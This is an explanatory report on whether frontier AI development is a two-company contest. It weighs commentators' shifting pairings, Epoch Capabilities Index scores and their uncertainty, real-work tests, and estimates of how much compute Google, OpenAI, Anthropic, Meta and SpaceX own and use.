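# Is the AI race a two-company contest? Where Meta, Apple and other large firms stand

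## What the two-company claim says, and which companies it names

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training one costs so much that few companies attempt it. Commentators often describe the competition among those few as a two-horse race, but they disagree about which two companies are in it. On November 26, 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, named Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google.

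Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, compared Anthropic and OpenAI on several measures and judged them "neck and neck". Their best public models tie at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic is ahead on annualized revenue ($81 billion against about $70 billion) and on commitments to pay for compute, the computing power used to research, train and run models (about $895 billion against $750 billion). Investors value the two companies nearly equally, with OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its last private funding round and Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion on the stock market. The list prices of their top models are the same.

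These figures show that Anthropic and OpenAI are close to each other, but the claim that only two companies remain depends on how far behind the others are, which the figures don't measure. Anthropic's valuation was also soon out of date. By Pejic's account, its shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, which would raise its valuation from $1.2 trillion to roughly $1.6 trillion and end the tie with OpenAI on value.

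Pejic, who writes about technology and finance, argues that three companies dominated frontier models until Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November cut them to two, Anthropic and Google. In Pejic's view, better models need ever larger spending on data centers, so the companies that can keep raising money will keep up. Anthropic raised $107 billion from the offering and a private placement, and it can now go back to public investors for more. But the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion when many had expected $2 trillion, and the shares slumped before recovering. Investors can now judge OpenAI against that weaker-than-expected result, and OpenAI's operating losses in the third quarter were 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI would probably have to sell shares below its last private valuation, which would raise comparatively little cash and hurt its reputation. Google avoids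 this problem because it designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and can put its models into search and phones. Pejic also thinks OpenAI made a strategic error by courting consumers first, while Anthropic now takes 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models.

Pejic's argument relies heavily on the premise that in frontier AI "cash often translates linearly to model quality". Google's experience in 2026 counts against this. Dias (2026) recounts in *Nothing is on Fire at Google* that the company promised its Gemini 3.5 Pro model for June 2026 and had still not released it in late September, and money was hardly the obstacle. OpenAI isn't short of funds yet either, since its revenue is growing by roughly half every quarter on Pejic's figures. Pejic's article therefore works better as a forecast of who can pay for the next several models than as a ranking of the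 current ones. As a forecast, it conflicts with Parekh's article less than the headlines suggest, because Parekh mostly weighed models and revenue as they stood in November, while Pejic weighed access to capital.

### The companies and the basic terms

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a checker scores the result. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training, inference and researchers' experiments compete for the same chips, so a company that sells more inference has less compute left to build its next model unless it gets more chips.

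Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and hosting firms can sell access to models they could never have trained. As a result, more companies can offer a strong model than can train one.

Google and Meta both train models, own data centers and reach users on a large scale. Most of the other firms depend on someone else for at least one of these activities.

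| Company | Models | Data centers | Devices and apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Mostly rents | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Claude | Mostly rents | Claude, Claude Code |
| Google | Gemini | Owns, and designs its own chips | Search, Android, Gmail |
| Meta | Muse Spark, earlier Llama | Owns, and also rents | Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp |
| SpaceX | Grok | Owns, and rents some out to rivals | Grok, a coding tool |
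| Microsoft | Trains some, leans on OpenAI and Anthropic | Owns | Windows, Office, Bing |
| Amazon | Trains some, resells Anthropic's and others' | Owns | Alexa, online store |
| Apple | Builds on Google's | Owns, on a smaller scale | iPhone, Mac |
| Nvidia | Trains some | Sells chips to most of the others | Graphics cards |
| Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot | Mostly open-weight | Short of compute | Chat apps |

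Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tracks five companies as the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. It estimates how much compute each company uses, which can differ greatly from how much it owns. According to a separate Epoch AI estimate, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How the named pair has changed since 2023

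The two companies usually named have changed more than once since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early 2023 they were Microsoft and Google. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. NPR's *Microsoft revamps Bing search engine to use artificial intelligence* (2023), dated February 7, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying "a race starts today". Two weeks later, *Google and Microsoft are in an AI arms race* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) described the two companies betting on rival search chatbots. They were competing over web search, where Google held about 90 percent of the market. OpenAI appeared mainly as Microsoft's supplier.

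By May 2024 OpenAI had replaced its backer, Microsoft, as the company paired with Google. Fast Company's *Google and OpenAI's announcements signal the end of the beginning* treated Google and OpenAI as the two leaders in chatbots. In the same week Goldman (2024), in *Google I/O shows why the search giant is sitting pretty against OpenAI*, said OpenAI had the better model for some kinds of reasoning and Google had better distribution, meaning the apps and devices through which a company can reach users. On December 5, 2025, Oreskovic (2025), in *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google*, still called them "the two AI superpowers". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just declared a "Code Red" over Google's latest Gemini model, three years after Google had its own "code red" over ChatGPT.

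Anthropic replaced Google as OpenAI's named rival in 2026, but the shift was uneven. On February 9, Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, presented OpenAI and Anthropic as rivals over agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Yet Dias recalls that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro topped a widely watched model index that same month, four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. As late as May 22, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) pointed to Gemini's 900 million regular users. Three weeks later, Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) described the two companies as direct rivals, each hurrying to sell shares before the other.

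Over the summer, the new pair became widely accepted. In July, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that frontier AI "increasingly felt like a two horse race between OpenAI vs Anthropic", and that Meta was the likeliest to catch up. In August, Google replaced the leadership of DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, agreed that there had been a clear "big 3" at the end of 2025, but wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had practically zero chance of regaining the lead. They wrote this before Google released Gemini 4. Less than four months later, Pejic replaced OpenAI with Google in the pair.

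Test scores alone can't explain this sequence, since some accounts dropped Google in a month when it had the top-scoring model. The pairs follow the main business news of the time at least as closely: search in 2023, consumer chatbots in 2024, agents and stock market listings in 2026. That is a reason to treat each pairing as an observation from a particular date, which could be outdated within a few months.

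Some writers counted more than two companies. *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 essay for investors, counts five credible American companies after new releases from SpaceX and Meta, and ten large labs worldwide when four Chinese firms and France's Mistral are included. That count is generous, since the essay also acknowledges that SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was not a true frontier model, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive mainly on price, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated in funding and revenue. A strict threshold for "credible" would reduce the five American companies to two or three. Much of the disagreement over the number depends on where each writer sets that threshold, which few of them state.

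### Three contests that share the word "race"

The word "race" adds to the confusion because it can refer to different goals. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several things the companies may be racing for, including talent, test scores, the best models and AI that improves itself. For counting competitors, it is useful to distinguish between having the most capable model, having the largest business, and being first to build an AI that automates AI research.

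Capability is the easiest to observe, because outsiders can test models, but only those that have been released. Parekh describes an internal OpenAI measure, log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, scores about 0.76, and an unreleased internal model scores about 0.73. Each lab runs this measurement on its own data, so nobody can use it to compare OpenAI's unreleased model with Anthropic's or Google's. Two labs whose public models are tied could still have a sizeable gap between their private ones, with either lab ahead.

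To have the largest business, a company needs a model that is good enough, reasonably priced and in front of many people, but not necessarily the best one. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia whom Goldman quoted in 2024, made this point about Google, whose apps already reach billions of users. Companies can also profit from a rival's success. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, which is easier to say because each company owns large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's cloud division is in a similar position. It is selling Anthropic specialized AI chips, which Kan and colleagues estimate at more than a fifth of those Google will ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. If Anthropic uses them to build a better model than Gemini, Google still earns revenue from the chips.

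Automating AI research differs from other goals because it could change the pace of everything else. According to *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, and some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. The most advanced form would be recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor. In the most extreme scenario Anthropic has described, as summarized by The Decoder, only the supply of compute limits the speed of progress. A joint statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It also warns that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

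Whether the field narrows depends heavily on this third goal. *The Warring States Period* describes two possible outcomes. If one lab shows credible evidence of self-improvement, money and talent will gather around it and widen its lead, perhaps until no one can catch up. If no lab does, the top position will keep rotating, more models will be good enough for most work, and companies will have to compete on distribution and cost. The first outcome assumes that a lead compounds faster than rivals can copy it. That is uncertain, because a competitor three months behind may soon automate its own research, and the size of the speed-up is hard to predict, according to the joint statement. Still, the first outcome is the only way a field of five could shrink to one without any of the other four running out of money or customers.

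Neither Parekh's scoreboard nor Pejic's account of the IPO measures progress on that goal. Revenue and capital contribute to it indirectly, by paying for compute. A company could also be ahead but keep its best system in-house, in which case sales and public test scores would show little of its lead.

### Counting competitors by size

Simply counting companies gives a giant and a straggler the same weight. Economists often use the effective number of competitors instead, which takes account of size:

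N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one company's share of the total, as a fraction. If three companies hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, and 1 divided by 0.38 is about 2.6. Three equal companies would give exactly 3, so this market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal companies.

Squaring the shares gives small companies very little weight. With two companies at 48 percent each and four more at 1 percent each, N is about 2.2. It would be correct to call that market a duopoly and also correct to say it has six competitors. The formula also doesn't identify the companies, so Parekh and Pejic could agree that N is close to 2 and still disagree about which two companies it represents.

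The result depends on which quantity the shares measure. Revenue, users and compute each have a total that can be divided among companies, and the same companies can give a different N for each. Test scores have no such total, so a model that scores 174 doesn't hold a larger share of anything than one that scores 170. For capability, it makes more sense to count the companies that have a model within a stated distance of the best one.

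## Model test scores: who leads and by how much

Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on public tests in November 2026. Google had come within three points of the lead in October. SpaceX and Meta were about half a year behind in September, when Epoch AI last published scores for all five companies together. Judging by the scores, the contest looks like a two-company race in some months and a three-company race in others, mainly because Google's position changes so much from one release to the next.

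### From many benchmarks to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Percentages from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, since 60 percent on a hard mathematics test may take more ability than 90 percent on an easy quiz. Few models are tested on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

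In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they give the score that the model should get on the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, α(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 percent. The same model should score 59 percent on WeirdML. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent requires about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range of capability, above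 which every model scores close to 100 percent.

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best account for all the recorded scores, and models that took several tests link those tests to one another. The resulting numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A model enters the index once it has at least four results between 10 and 90 percent, after an adjustment that makes the tests comparable. The index belongs to Epoch AI, which discloses in its *Acknowledgements* that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, supported the research behind it.

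### The Bayesian version and its uncertainty

Until November 2026 the program found one best-fitting set of values, and Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. The uncertainty estimates varied between runs. Claude Fable 5's 90 percent interval was 11 points wide in one run and about 6 in another.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced the earlier method with one that starts from a wide range of possible values for each model's capability and each test's difficulty, then uses the test results to narrow it. The program produces thousands of plausible versions of the scale. A model's published score is its average across those versions, and its 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. Epoch AI can also estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another by counting how often it scores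 higher across the versions. Using this method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The 99 percent figure can be right even though Astra and Fable 5.1 were just three points apart in October, because two models with overlapping intervals can still have a fairly clear order. Each interval describes a model's position relative to the two anchors, which are now well below the frontier. Much of the uncertainty about a top model's score is probably about how far the scale stretches above 150, and a change there would raise or lower all the top scores together.

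Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out a weakness in the new version. The curve in the formula never reaches 100 percent, so the program replaces a perfect score with 99.9 percent before fitting. On a test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a score of 99 percent corresponds to a capability of about 167, 99.9 percent to about 178, and 99.99 percent to about 189. The full fit draws on many tests and allows for noise, which dampens the effect, but the newest models are still the most exposed to it because they have near-perfect scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a profile of one older model, lists a best score of 100 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 97 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

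### The order since September

The scores below come from a single Epoch AI run of the older version, dated September 1, 2026. The run included models from every large American developer except Apple. Each row gives the company's highest-scoring model.

| Company | Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
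| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5 |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines, a startup | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150.2 | 147.2–151.9 | 11 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 143.1 | 141.1–144.8 | 17 |
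| Microsoft | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | 125.3–132.4 | – |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | December 2024 | 123.9 | 111.1–126.6 | – |

The last column converts each gap in points to months, using Epoch AI's finding that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Meta's gap is (162.5 − 155.2) × 12/14, or about 6.3 months. Release dates give a similar answer. In early February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex already scored higher than Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2, which SpaceX and Meta released six months later.

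In September, the index supported the claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI were in the lead. The intervals for SpaceX and Meta lie entirely below those for the top two, and Google's overlaps them by less than a point. Google, SpaceX and Meta were too close to rank confidently, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, was level with them at 157.3. The rows for Microsoft and Amazon are of little use here because their newest scored models were almost two years old. Their figures mostly reflect a lack of recent test results, and the 14-point trend doesn't extend back to scores that low.

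Google moved to within three points of the lead in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168. At a rate of 14 points a year, a three-point gap equals about 2.6 months. Google would therefore join Anthropic and OpenAI in the leader group if the threshold were three months, but not if it were two.

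On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it, according to Parekh's scoreboard. Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, was then eight points behind, or about seven months. This comparison mixes scores from before and after the change to the Bayesian version, but GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on both versions, so the mismatch is probably small. More importantly, Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, so Argon's score understates the company's position.

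Scores quoted from different dates may not be comparable, because Epoch AI fits all the models jointly and new results for some can shift the rest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, but by October 23 their scores were 169 and 166. A difference of two or three points between two articles may therefore mean nothing. Calculating Meta's lag from its 155 and November's 174 would give 16 months, but that compares an August model with a November one and mixes two versions of the index.

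### How far to trust a gap in months

Converting points into months assumes that the frontier keeps moving at the same speed, and it may have sped up. The trend that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June implied a best score of 168 in mid-November, with a 90 percent range from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose by about 11.5 points, or 2.3 a month, which is twice the trend. At that speed, an eight-point gap equals three and a half months. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but the possible speedup makes "seven months behind" a rough estimate.

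The point gaps between models are also less reliable than their ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper at a given quality. Zhu then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank agreement of 0.998, but the distances between them changed enough to move the estimated yearly fall in prices (originally 0.73 log points) by 0.49 log points.

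The history of record scores avoids some of these problems because it depends mostly on the order of the models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. No other company has led the index since GPT-4.

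### Other tests, other orders

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a second index, which covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The two indexes mostly agree about which companies are at the top. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1, and Astra cost about 40 percent less. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 led with 65 by November 11. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and it generated almost four times as much text as the median competitor. Many customers would do better with a slightly weaker model that answers in seconds. Artificial Analysis had revised its index on October 27, so the 65 isn't comparable with earlier scores.

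Below the top, two indexes can rank the same companies' models differently. Dias recalled that Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by four points on one model index in February, but on the ECI Gemini scored slightly lower, at 154.6 against 155.0.

The order also depends on the subject. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the main index. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader, set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored only 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have a similar weakness on GDPx, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 tasks in the 11 fields the firm considers most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. When the benchmark launched on November 2, the best model scored only 12 percent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases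 on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 26 GPT-6.2 Astra was in first place but did badly at software engineering. It also called Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated.

The split doesn't hold on every test. On Terminal Bench 4.0, which tests long jobs at a computer's command line, MindStudio reports 57.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's lead in software may matter more to a software company choosing a supplier than a tie on the general index.

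### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Models that tie on the index can also differ widely in practical work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own organization, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent.

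*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two were roughly tied on the ECI at the time. OpenAI's new model scored about five points higher on the ECI than its predecessor but showed no visible gain on this test. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

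This is the best evidence that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in late 2026, but the test is small. With only 11 tasks, a 17-point gap equals a little under two tasks' full marks, so a few odd results could produce much of it. The tasks also come from one research group, and a law firm or a factory might get a different ranking. Even so, graders who look at finished work can catch failures that an automatic checker misses, and developers have had less chance to train for tasks like these.

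### Effort, preparation and unreleased models

A model's score depends partly on the effort setting the tester chooses. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 at its maximum setting and 43 at its lowest. That 14-point difference is twice the gap in September between Astra and OpenAI's previous flagship. Scores also depend on test conditions. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. MindStudio notes that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, and that OpenAI's chart compared the result with older models tested under less favorable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the product. But a company that spends more on preparing its model for a test will look further ahead than it is, and a smaller rival is less likely to have engineers available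 for that work.

Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates some scores, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which limits the distortion when a company publishes only its best results. Artificial Analysis has gone further and now bases 60 percent of its index on private tests or tests with withheld answers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Some benchmarks are also faulty. Of eight that Epoch AI reviewed in October, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to assess the other four, as Mantell and Stewart reported.

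The largest omission is models that companies haven't released to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. It scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yet the main index's list of records shows OpenAI leading from December until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Someone relying on the public record would have missed that Anthropic was already ahead in at least one important field. Anthropic's internal measure, like OpenAI's log-perplexity, doesn't help compare companies. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that this measure is a private version of the ECI that includes internal tests, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

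Public scores can also understate a company's position, as Google's did in the autumn. Its best new model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 157 points. Six weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The top score usually takes almost eight months to rise that much, and Google can hardly have done eight months of research in six weeks. Flash is its line of small, cheap models, and the larger model it had promised, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Much of Google's apparent lag was therefore probably due to the timing of its releases, and the same could be true of Meta or SpaceX. A company with enough chips and researchers can return to the leading group with a single release, so a low score in one month is weak evidence that it has dropped out of the race.

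## Computing power: who owns it and who uses it

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company. OpenAI owned almost none, but it probably used slightly more for its models than Google's own lab did. The distribution of compute doesn't support the idea of a two-company race, because five American labs each had access to a very large amount, and the lab with the most had less than three times as much as the lab with the least.

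Epoch AI estimates ownership and use separately, and measures both in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, so it is a better guide to training, which depends mostly on raw speed, than to inference.

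### Who owns the chips

Most buyers don't disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI starts with the sellers' sales figures. Nvidia reports its data center revenue and says roughly how much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It doesn't publish a figure for each company, so Epoch AI divides the hyperscaler total with the help of outside analysts' estimates. It attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13 percent to Meta, about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle.

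Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital expenditure even as Meta was building rapidly for AI. Epoch AI finds this implausible, so it uses a higher share. It also allows for the discount of 5 to 10 percent that hyperscalers get. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than others, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as they would get at the average price. With h at one half, that is 1.03 to 1.06 times as many.

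Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of these chips from suppliers' revenue and company statements, and counts them all as owned by the company that designed them.

Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers is the weakest step, because most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, which can be months before the chip is running. The main figures also leave out chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

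By this method, the five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in its own TPUs. Google buys less from Nvidia than Microsoft or Meta does, so its first place depends on the TPUs. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world total.

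Other published figures differ mainly because they cover different dates or chips. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at more than 15 million, but by May Epoch AI's figure was about 20 million. The January count probably stopped at the third quarter of 2025, for which Epoch AI's later estimate is about 16 million. Epoch AI also estimates that roughly 16 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Counting only Nvidia's chips lowers the hyperscalers' share from 71 percent to around 60 percent.

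### How much each lab uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five labs used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last two columns, calculated from the medians, give each lab's share of the five-lab total and the square of that share.

| Lab | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share | Share squared |
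|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The squared shares add up to 0.222, so the effective number of competitors is 1/0.222, or about 4.5 out of a possible 5. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used 54 percent of the total.

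These results cover only the five labs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch started with the largest American developers because it knows that part of the industry best. Epoch hasn't yet covered the Chinese labs and doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own models. Adding any of these companies would raise the effective number.

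Errors in the medians could change the order of the labs but would hardly reduce the field to two. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both at the top of their intervals and the other three labs were at the bottom, the two would hold 70 percent of the total, and the effective number of labs would still be about 3.6.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmest, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the capacity figures.

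The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small. About half of that capacity probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI accounts for this by multiplying 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

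Reported spending suggests a lower number, but the higher estimate is more believable. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, and if its compute were in the same proportion, it would have had only about 0.7 million. Two Amazon sites probably supplied 0.5 to 0.7 million on their own, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. The bill could have been small because the chips were cheaper or because growth came late in the year.

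OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may also be larger than the table shows. Anthropic's figure includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers, while OpenAI's probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its customers. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's figure by as much as a quarter.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned and estimates that 3.42 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

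0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Multiplying 3.42 million by 0.46 gives about 1.58 million. Only the even split comes from Google, and the other two percentages are largely guesses. The estimate for Meta is weak for the same reason, as Epoch AI assumes that a little over half of Meta's running chips served its AI lab and calls this assumption "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind is uncertain, since DeepMind's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

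SpaceX has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips are at two well-documented sites near Memphis. Epoch AI's methodology page lists 635,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceX, while the announcement listed 615,000, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

### Why Google and Meta own more than their labs use

Google's other large use of compute is renting it out. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $30.7 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Some of that comes from selling Gemini to businesses, and Epoch AI counts the compute for this as DeepMind's use. Much of the rest comes from customers running their own or other companies' models. Google also needs chips for search, translation and choosing advertisements. Search and related products brought in $63.4 billion that quarter,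 so Google has good reason to keep giving them enough compute.

Meta had no cloud business when it bought most of these chips. It uses many of them for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that each person sees on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are now large AI models, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital expenditure that year would go to its core business, which includes these systems. It later began hiring heavily for Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the lab's share of that spending has probably grown.

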